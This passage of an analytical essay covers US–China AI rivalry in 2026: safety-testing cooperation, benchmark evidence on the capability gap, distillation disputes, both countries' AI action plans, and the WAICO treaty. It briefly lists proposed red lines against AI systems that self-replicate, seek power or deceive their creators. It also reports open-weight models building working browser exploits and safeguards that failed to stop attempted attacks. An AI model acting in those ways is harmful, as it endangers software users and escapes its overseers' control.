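This is a good argument for keeping the most sensitive tests among allies, but a much weaker one for excluding China from the exercises the network ran, which relied heavily on public benchmarks and open-weight models. The members also withhold some information from the public. Canada's institute has recommended being open about methods while withholding sensitive data on weapons and hacking, and the network could have applied the same rule to a Chinese participant.

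The last objection is that Chinese officials do not mean what they say about safety. Wong and Fedasiuk think Beijing's international engagement may have been more performance than substance. But MIRI, an American research institute that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, collects warnings by prominent Chinese figures in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). One of them, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. These warnings make it hard to claim that nobody in China takes the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence of what the government would do if safety conflicted with growth. Singer and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, CnAISDA's work abroad had not led to rigorous testing requirements in China.

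Joint testing would have been one way to find out, because Chinese participants would have had to produce results that other institutes could check. Wong and Fedasiuk, who criticize Beijing's approach, also want Washington to take part in multilateral AI forums so that China does not write the rules alone.

### The scientists' channels

Scientists from both countries kept working together while the official network excluded China. The governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, in January 2025, had an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, including the United States and China. The report does not recommend particular policies, which makes it easier for rivals to support. Even so, the United States declined to back the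 second edition in February 2026.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller private meetings that have brought together senior scientists such as Bengio and Yao since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its creators. The Shanghai framework included most of these dangers 16 months later. The dialogues may have helped spread the ideas, but by then researchers in many countries were discussing the same risks.

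In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore and drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. Participants came from American companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Chinese institutions including Tsinghua University. They divided the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. They also argued that sharing some of this work is in competitors' own interest, because an accident with one company's or country's AI could harm the others.

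Ordinary academic collaboration also continued. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a February 2026 paper, lists contributors from Concordia AI alongside others from Oxford, MIT and Stanford. American export controls are less of an obstacle to this kind of work because the researchers intend to publish it.

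## DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and the evidence on who leads

The United States leads China in frontier AI. In most broad tests published up to early December 2026, an American company had the best model, and the best Chinese one was roughly four to nine months behind. China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It is also ahead in electricity supply, research papers and factory robots, but these have less to do with who builds the most capable model.

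CAISI has published the most detailed results, but it is not a neutral party, so its figures need checking against other people's.

### Chinese releases from R1 to Kimi K3

The belief that China had caught up dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* repeats the story that alarmed investors, that a little-known lab had matched the best American models in two months for less than $6 million. Stock markets fell around the world. The cost figure was misleading because it covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on, not salaries, earlier experiments or buying chips.

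R1 also mattered less to paying customers than to investors. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, which is probably an exaggeration. It contrasts R1 with the Chinese models of summer 2026, which can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

By then several Chinese companies were competing near the top of the field. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Zhipu followed with GLM-5.3 in August, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. A Bloomberg analyst said Kimi K3 showed that Zhipu's success "was not a one-off", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). An American lead is less secure against four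 or five strong companies than against one, because any of them might make the next advance.

### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. To combine the scores, CAISI adapted item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. A simple average would have treated a point on an easy benchmark as equal to a point on a hard one.

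The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

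A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and gave the five subject areas equal weight. It converted the abilities into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, each give or take 28. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds on any given task. (CAISI's later reports describe the scale as tenfold odds for every 400 points, which gives 14 times. The difference is only rounding.)

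GPT-5.5 has twelve times V4's odds of solving a task, but how much this raises its success rate depends on how hard the task is. If V4 has a 10% chance on a hard task, GPT-5.5 has about a 58% chance, a gap of 48 percentage points. If V4 has a 95% chance on an easy one, GPT-5.5 has more than a 99% chance, a gap of fewer than five points.

The model also represents ability as a single number. A system that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking gets a score in between, which may not predict its performance in either area very well.

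To express the gap in months, CAISI compared V4 with an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted separate trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models, and these were roughly eight months apart as well.

### Why DeepSeek's figures suggested two months

DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out some two months earlier. CAISI's scores show how both sides could report their results accurately and still disagree:

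| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve advanced high-school mathematics problems | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
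| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the first three benchmarks, much as DeepSeek reported. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the other three, which DeepSeek's report did not include.

Two of those three benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, were held out, so developers could not easily train on the questions. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes how labs commonly buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. This is not necessarily cheating, but it raises scores on well-known tests faster than it raises general ability. It cannot fully explain V4's results, because V4 also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which is public. V4 seems to have more trouble with long or unfamiliar tasks than with exam questions, which have become too easy to separate the best models.

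Zhipu likewise said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, so the gap with US models may have shrunk since V4. The comparison with V4 is rough, because CAISI's July scores no longer included abstract reasoning, one of V4's weaker areas.

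### Whether to trust CAISI

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and its mandate includes promoting American dominance in AI standards. In its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, CAISI said the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The report reads more like a case for buying American than a test result. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so outsiders cannot check it. CAISI also chose the subject areas and their weights.

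It is less clear which way this interest would bias the results. An agency that wanted to help American companies sell their models would exaggerate the gap, but one that wanted tougher controls or a larger budget might understate it.

CAISI also took sensible precautions, choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running V4 properly. It found V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its finding on cost from the year before. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt from Zhipu that raised the model's scores by 5–10%.

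Other testers found gaps of a similar size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 with American models on hacking. On short tasks, V4 matched a model released five months earlier, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than one released seven months earlier. Britain is an American ally, so this check is not fully independent, but Britain has no obvious reason to favour CAISI. The eight-month figure may be somewhat high, but the evidence does not support the suspicion that CAISI invented the gap.

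### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. This was the best result yet for a Chinese model against American rivals.

A week later the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. They used ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw in the software that powers the Chrome browser and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target. The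 American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

In a second test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

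The institutes called these results preliminary, and they had tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. That is a fair way to compare ability, but ordinary customers could not use those versions. It matters even more which American models Kimi K3 is compared with. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored Opus 4.8 at 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 at 41%, which would put Kimi K3 not far behind models that Americans had been using that spring. The test set-up may have changed slightly between the two reports, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier one and 24% in the later one.

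Private testers found much the same pattern. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the challenges in the company's hardest set.

A model several months behind the leader can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks for the two institutes, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. For a shared safety standard, whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold may matter more than how far behind it is.

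### Rankings and other estimates

Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of benchmarks, placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it gave Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 60 points each, three fewer than Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

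The earlier gap of three points and the later one of 18 are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests during the autumn. It added some on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model invents answers. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 53 soon after the September revision, ten points below an older Anthropic model's score in August. But the best Chinese model did fall in the ranking. It was behind only two American models in July, and behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta by late November.

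Other organisations have published estimates that measure different things, though people often quote them as if they measured the same thing. Stanford University's annual AI Index concluded that the US–China performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap using a set of tests called LiveBench, and its latest figure was the lowest on record, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compared open and closed models using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. Epoch AI has compared open and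 closed models twice, and the second comparison, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covered only hacking.

| Date in 2026 | Tester | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford AI Index | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
| May | CAISI | V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
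| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | About 6 months |
| July | UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| September | Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best Chinese and American models on LiveBench | About 3%, down from 9% in May |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

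Tom's Hardware also suggested in late November that the gap might grow to nine months, assuming that American curbs on chips and distillation would slow Chinese developers. In December Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year.

### Why the estimates differ

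A model can score within 3% of a rival and still be several months behind it. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to Inc. Russia. When both models solve most of the tasks, even a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score, as with V4 and GPT-5.5 on mathematics. Only three Chinese models made LiveBench's top 15.

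Stanford's percentage is harder to interpret. It appears to come from a rating system in which people choose the better of two models' answers. Such ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. On CAISI's scale, V4 is 37% below GPT-5.5, but adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut that to 20% without changing any prediction. These ratings also measure which answer people prefer, and most people's questions do not need the best model. Stanford could therefore find that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, while Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American.

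*How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understated the lag of open models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference may arise because private tests overstate the lag. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs a model badly will lower its score.

Comparing open with closed models is also different from comparing China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar results because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and American companies such as OpenAI have released open ones.

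Even the conversion into months is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI found that open models were four months and eight points behind on its index, and compared the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the eight-point gap could reasonably imply a lag twice as long.

Nearly all these estimates leave out unreleased models. CAISI's May comparison did not include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public and which later scored 57% on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. An estimate of the gap between public models suits a business choosing a supplier, but a government worried about military power would also want to know about unreleased ones.

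Four to eight months is a reasonable range for how far public Chinese models trail US ones in 2026. The lower end fits open models just after a strong Chinese release, and the upper end fits difficult tasks that developers have not seen. There is some evidence that the gap narrowed in the first half of the year and widened again in the autumn, but the autumn evidence comes mostly from one ranking whose tests changed.

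### The distillation dispute

American companies say Chinese developers have kept up partly through distillation, by training their own models on answers collected from stronger American ones. Distillation is common, and a company can legitimately use it to make a smaller version of its own model. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

The White House warned in April 2026 that China was distilling American models on an "industrial scale". DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that after Kimi K3 came out in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious,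 and targeted distillation activities". Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude.

Beijing called the accusations unfounded and the threatened sanctions "technological bullying". It said many AI companies use distillation and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Several of the Chinese companies deny that copying explains their progress. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute noted that the American charge was narrower than Beijing's answer implied, because the three agencies objected to unauthorised access and the extraction of restricted capabilities rather than to ordinary distillation. She also said the allegations were still contested.

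How much distillation helped is a separate question from whether it was permissible. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, attributed much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and money. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Kimi K3 was very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a preliminary estimate put its score on Epoch AI's index exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If Moonshot had gained a sudden advantage from copying Fable, Kimi K3 should have scored above that trend. But this evidence cannot rule out that steady copying over several years raised the whole trend.

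The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation might also explain why Chinese models do better on popular benchmarks than on hacking. American companies train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, so a developer collecting answers from those models would get few good examples. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown it to be true. Neaher compared distillation to teaching students to pass a test without fully understanding the subject.

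A developer that depends on copying is likely to remain a follower, because someone else must build the better model first. So the more American officials attribute China's progress to distillation, the less reason they have to fear that China will overtake them, unless Chinese developers stop needing it. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, which could have tested how much those developers depend on distillation, but the new chip rule arrived a month later, so it will be difficult to tell which caused any slowdown.

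### Downloads, prices and use

China's clearest lead is in open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in the world in late November, though smaller American companies were catching up. Thinking Machines had just released a small open model that tied with Alibaba's on Artificial Analysis's ranking.

Mozilla counted seven Chinese open-weight models among the ten that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. American companies seem to earn most of the revenue, however. The Linux Foundation found that closed models took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The two figures are a year apart, so the Chinese share of revenue may have grown since, and OpenRouter does not include customers who buy directly from the model's developer.

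Chinese releases vary widely in popularity. CAISI found that a month after Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, people had downloaded it only a tenth as often as R1 at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's open model. Users also need enough hardware to run the weights they download. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips.

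Chinese models are often much cheaper than American ones, but the size of the advantage depends on the comparison. UK AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4 Pro cost 28 cents on hacking tasks that both models always solved. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model of similar ability, and found that V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. On Artificial Analysis's tests in August, GLM-5.3 cost 68 cents a task and Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34. Prices are also weak evidence of efficiency, because a company can sell at a loss to win customers.

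Many customers will accept a slightly worse model at a much lower price. Chinese businesses, government services and phone makers already use domestic models widely, and popular open models could spread Chinese formats and tools abroad without any vote in a standards body. Wide use doesn't show that China can build the most capable model, but it might help China do so later by bringing in revenue and feedback.

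### Electricity, research, robots and talent

People who expect China to overtake the United States in AI often point to inputs, such as electricity, or to related factors. The electricity figures below come from SAN, and the others come from Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Business Today.

| Measure | China | United States | Bearing on frontier capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generating capacity, 2025 | More than 540 gigawatts | 54 gigawatts | Indirect, because data centres also need chips |
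| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.6% | Weak |
| Share of AI citations | 20.6% | 12.6% | Weak |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | Moderate |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | Weak |
| Major AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | Direct |
| Disclosed private investment, 2025 | Less than a twentieth of the American total | $285.9 billion | Strong, though China's state funding is missing |

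Electricity is China's most serious advantage. American companies are struggling to get enough power for new data centres, while China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and can add more quickly. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that chips are the tighter limit. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it cannot replace the chips they lack. This argument holds for the next year or two, but if China learned to make good chips in large numbers, its power supply would matter a great deal.

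The number of papers and patents measures activity more than ability. Chinese institutions have incentives to file many patents, and American companies keep much of their best work secret. The most-cited papers are a better guide. In 2021, China had 33 of the top 100 and the United States had 64, and since then China's count has risen while the American count has fallen.

China also installs more industrial robots than any other country. This gives it an advantage in using AI in factories, and perhaps in collecting data on physical work, but does not help it train better language models.

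The number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to SAN, but many Chinese-born researchers already there have stayed. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still at American institutions in 2025. The United States therefore relies partly on past immigration, which protects its position now but may not in ten years. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, by Qian's estimate, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

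Qian is also sceptical that China's large population and extensive surveillance give it better training data. Companies in both countries train largely on the same internet, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese. Platforms such as WeChat block outside companies from collecting their content, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. Developers now spend a growing share of their computing power on later stages of training, which need carefully designed tasks and expert answers. China's industry for producing these is still young, and Chinese labs buy some of them from outside.

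## The American and Chinese plans of July 2025 and the organisations that followed

A country can influence how others use AI without having the best model, by selling them equipment, training their engineers or helping write their rules. In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments both published plans to do this. The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. Three days later Premier Li Qiang announced China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) reports.

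The American plan contains more than 90 policy actions, according to Asia Times, and most name the federal departments responsible. The Chinese plan has 13 points addressed to the whole world, but it sets no deadlines and assigns no tasks to any Chinese ministry. The American plan is therefore better evidence of what its government intends to do than the Chinese plan, which is more useful as evidence of how China's government would like others to see it.

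### The American plan

Three of President Trump's officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the American plan's introduction, which Ernest Chiang's website reproduces. They describe a race for "global dominance" in AI, compare it to the space race, and predict that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".

The prediction is plausible for formats and interfaces that spread through use. If a health ministry buys American chips, models and software together, its engineers will write programs that work with them, and the next supplier will have to be compatible. Chinese companies adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for much the same reason. The prediction is less plausible for ISO and IEC standards, because each national body has one vote regardless of the size of its country's industry. It does not fit shared safety standards at all,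 because selling more chips than China would not settle how much help with biological weapons a model may give before its developer has to act.

America's AI Action Plan said that open-weight models "could become global standards" in parts of business and research, and called for the leading ones to be American. A year later the best open-weight models were Chinese, so by the same reasoning Chinese models could become the standards.

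The plan gives much of the domestic work on standards to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), NIST was to bring companies and researchers together to develop national standards for AI in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture. It was also to develop common ways of measuring AI systems, and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk.

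The American plan's section on standards abroad, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, which manages internet addresses. It says that too many of these bodies' efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

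China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, so the complaint about those two must mainly concern regulation. The complaint about Chinese companies fits the ITU best, since participants there have described large numbers of weak Chinese proposals. The section does not name ISO or IEC, although the instruction that follows covers all standards bodies. The State and Commerce Departments are to use the American position in these bodies to argue "vigorously" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, which officials can do only if they attend.

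Elsewhere in the plan, China appears mainly as a country to test, watch and deny technology to. CAISI was to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and look for backdoors. Allies were to adopt American export controls and not "backfill", meaning sell China what American companies could not. The plan suggested tariffs on allies that backfilled. It also favoured agreements among small groups of countries over relying only on treaty bodies with wide membership.

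### The Chinese plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as an "international public good" and the UN as the main channel for governing it. The plan does not mention the United States or any other country, and it contains nothing about winning. The nearest thing to a complaint is a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which readers in 2025 would have connected with American chip controls.

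Point 8 of the Chinese plan supports more dialogue among national standards bodies and a role for the ITU, ISO and IEC, with industry helping to speed up work on security and ethics. Other points propose a unified system of standards for computing power, and standards for how much energy and water AI uses. The plan does not mention the IEEE, which briefly barred Huawei reviewers in 2019, but that may simply be because the IEEE is a professional association and the plan is addressed to governments.

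| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who should write standards | NIST with companies and researchers at home; American diplomats and officials press their case abroad | National and international bodies together, with industry speeding up the work |
| Which international bodies | Six named, all as places where governance has gone wrong | ITU, ISO and IEC for standards; the UN for governance |
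| How standards spread | Other countries buy American technology | Countries agree on them, and richer ones help poorer ones to take part |
| The other country | A rival whose influence officials should counter | Not mentioned |
| Safety testing | American agencies test American and foreign models for security risks | A widely recognised framework, shared risk information and mutual recognition of assessments |

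Mutual recognition is the most specific of the Chinese safety proposals. A laboratory in one country would test a model, and regulators in another would accept the result without repeating the test. Countries already do this for many ordinary products, after agreeing first on a test method and then on how to check that each laboratory follows it. The safety institutes' joint exercises showed how much work it would take to agree on a method for AI, since changing a single setting could change a model's score. The Chinese plan lists "mutual recognition platforms" among ways to help developing countries, though a country with no laboratory of its own would mostly be accepting other countries' results. The plan does not explain how the platforms would work.

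The wording of the Chinese plan is much friendlier to the existing standards bodies than that of the American plan. But China wants more influence in ISO, so it has a reason to praise it, and in December 2025 a senior standards official in Beijing described plans for domestic testing methods. The American plan is harsher towards the standards bodies than American practice is, since an American chaired SC 42 when the plan came out and ANSI still runs the committee's secretariat.

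### The American export programme and Pax Silica

President Trump signed an executive order called *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* on the day the White House released the plan, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). A "stack" is all the layers of technology needed to run a system. The order set up the American AI Exports Program to sell complete stacks of US technology abroad, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

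Groups of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department. Under the order, each package must include chips, data storage and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for particular uses such as health care or farming. If the department selects a package, other agencies can help close the sale. They include the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, and the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries.

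The action plan describes these as deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", so the programme could spread American standards without a vote in any committee. A government that wants the package, and perhaps the loan, accepts its requirements. These might be sensible and might even follow ISO texts, but the buyer would have had no part in writing them, a grievance Chinese diplomats appeal to when they talk to developing countries.

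American chip policy makes the packages harder to sell. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires sellers to get a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia and four other countries. The United States also changes its rules every year, which might make an Indonesian minister doubt that it is a safe supplier for a national health system.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025 with a declaration on securing the supply of minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. Pax Silica's members want to depend less on suppliers that might cut them off, most obviously China, which controls gallium and rare earths. The first signatories included the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026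 and India in February. In July 2026 the United States added another initiative, AI SPARK.

Pax Silica coordinates purchases, investment and the protection of technology, so it does not duplicate the work of SC 42 or the network of safety institutes. It could affect standards indirectly if its members agreed on security requirements for "trusted" data centres that no Chinese supplier could meet. However, because the group is closed, it would struggle to have those requirements accepted as an international standard under WTO rules.

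### From the 2023 initiative to WAICO

China had been working towards an organisation of its own since at least October 2023, when Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative. This statement of principles supported an international AI body under the UN and opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies. Wong and Fedasiuk list two later steps: a 2024 plan to help developing countries build their AI abilities, and the action plan of July 2025.

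Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference where he announced China's plan. The organisers also opened a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which was to contribute to "widely accepted global frameworks and regulatory standards", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025).

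TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that for a year no country formally announced that it would join WAICO. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at a ceremony attended by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance.

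CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed at the end of the month. The total later reached 38. A country that signs a treaty of this kind is not normally bound by it until its own authorities approve it. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to approve the agreement and that WAICO was not yet fully operational.

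Russia then accepted the agreement by a government decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The paper gives the same date for the agreement's entry into force, but this may be the decree's date mistaken for the agreement's, since no other member was known to have approved the treaty three weeks earlier. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the original text and receives the other members' approvals.

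### WAICO's powers and its mandate over standards

The agreement covers WAICO's purposes, functions, organs, decision-making and membership, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), another state media report. WAICO is to have three priorities. The first is helping developing countries with training, joint research and access to AI. The second is matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects. The third is supporting the UN's role and a fairer system of global governance.

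None of these is a power to regulate. Xinhua adds that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with outsiders or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development, which leaves some room for constraints considered necessary. The assurance was probably meant for governments that also want to buy American chips. Having offered it while still recruiting members, the organisation is unlikely to impose much on them soon.

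RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists "harmonizing technical standards" and making systems work together among WAICO's functions. The RCC brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet countries. Harmonising could mean encouraging WAICO's members to adopt ISO and IEC texts, which would reduce fragmentation. It could also mean promoting Chinese national standards, such as those for connecting AI agents, as a common set for members. If these conflicted with the standards used in the rest of the world, they would cause the kind of split that rivalry has not yet produced in SC 42.

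WAICO's members could also coordinate their votes in the existing bodies. Blocking a standard would be far easier than passing one, because countries outside the committee can vote at the enquiry stage and just over a quarter of all votes is enough to stop a draft. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 supported a draft and 17 outside countries voted against it, the draft would fail, because those 17 would make up just over a quarter of the 66 votes. Each opposing country would have to supply technical comments with its vote, and other countries would notice the coordination. There is no evidence that anyone has planned this.

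The more immediate doubt is whether WAICO will do much. China is the only member with developers close to the frontier, so WAICO cannot produce a safety standard that American and Chinese companies both accept unless the Americans take part from outside. Its second priority resembles trade promotion, and China, its host, is also the largest supplier in the group. Most descriptions of its work come from the Chinese government or its media. The headline of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) credits mankind with creating WAICO, although only about a fifth of the UN's member states belong to it.

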